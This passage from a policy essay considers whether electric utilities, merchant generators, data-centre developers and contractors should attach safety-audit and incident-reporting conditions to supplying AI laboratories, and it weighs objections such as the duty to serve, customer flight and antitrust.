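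Another objection is that suppliers know nothing about AI safety. Bashir and colleagues explain that the grid developed on the principle that a utility need not know what its customers do, and an ordinary meter records only how much they use. The condition therefore leaves the judgment to outside evaluators, and the supplier has to check only that a report arrived. That works if the evaluators reach clear conclusions, but METR and Redwood Research could not reach one about OpenAI's repairs. A supplier that receives an inconclusive report should treat the problem as unresolved in any decision about expansion, while accepting that the laboratory has met its duty to publish the report.

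A laboratory that dislikes the condition can also go elsewhere. In Georgia it could choose another electricity supplier at the outset, and in many places it could generate its own power. How likely it is to leave depends on how much the condition costs. Even if an audit cost $10 million, an invented and probably too high figure, that would be less than the roughly $11 million a day that idle chips would waste at Abilene. Few laboratories would give up an early connection date to avoid the audit, but they would try hard to avoid a supplier that could halt their training for months. Suppliers can therefore impose mild conditions, but the strongest ones would drive laboratories away.

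Suppliers could reduce the threat by adopting the same terms. The White House's pledge on electricity costs has hundreds of signatories, so common terms are possible, although a president arranged that pledge. Competitors that agreed to refuse certain customers might break antitrust law. Utilities could avoid much of that risk by asking their commissions to put the condition in a public tariff, which other states could copy.

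The most serious objection is that power companies should not regulate AI. The reasons that support the duty to serve make this objection decisive against a clause that would let a utility cut off a laboratory whenever the utility judged the training too dangerous. Developers may also have conflicts of interest. For example, OpenAI is an investor in SB Energy, so SB Energy would be poorly placed to judge one of OpenAI's rivals.

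The objection is weaker against requiring a laboratory to publish an audit and report incidents, because the supplier doesn't decide which models may exist. But a supplier can still use a reporting requirement to harass customers, so a utility should impose one only through its commission, where the laboratory and the public can contest it. A developer doesn't need that permission, because a laboratory that rejects its terms can look for another landlord and loses nothing it was entitled to.

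### The duties that remain

A utility has a duty to ask its few largest customers about their safeguards, and to tell its commission if the answers are alarming. It has no duty to refuse a laboratory or to disconnect one on its own judgment, and it would usually be wrong to try. It should seek approval to require customers to report serious incidents, since its legal case is strongest there, and ask the commission or the legislature whether it may also require audits. It should avoid terms that make a safety pause more expensive than is needed to protect other customers. TVA could do all this sooner than most utilities because it sets its own terms.

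A merchant generator can do more. Before it commits a gigawatt to one laboratory for twenty years, it can require audits and incident reports, and decline the contract if the laboratory refuses. The case for doing so is strongest for the owner of an on-site plant with a single customer. A generator that sells its output into a regional market has no single customer on which to impose these terms.

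The developer has the heaviest duties of the four because no law requires it to accept a tenant and it can set the terms of the lease. It should ask for the latest outside evaluation before signing, include a condition like this one in the lease, and refuse to expand a campus while serious problems are unresolved. If a laboratory won't answer basic questions about its safeguards, the developer should not build for it.

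Most contractors can do little. The lead contractor on a campus could ask the developer whether the lease includes a safety condition, and turn down the job if it found the answer unsatisfactory. An electrician three subcontracts down could not get an answer, so it would be unreasonable to blame her for not asking.
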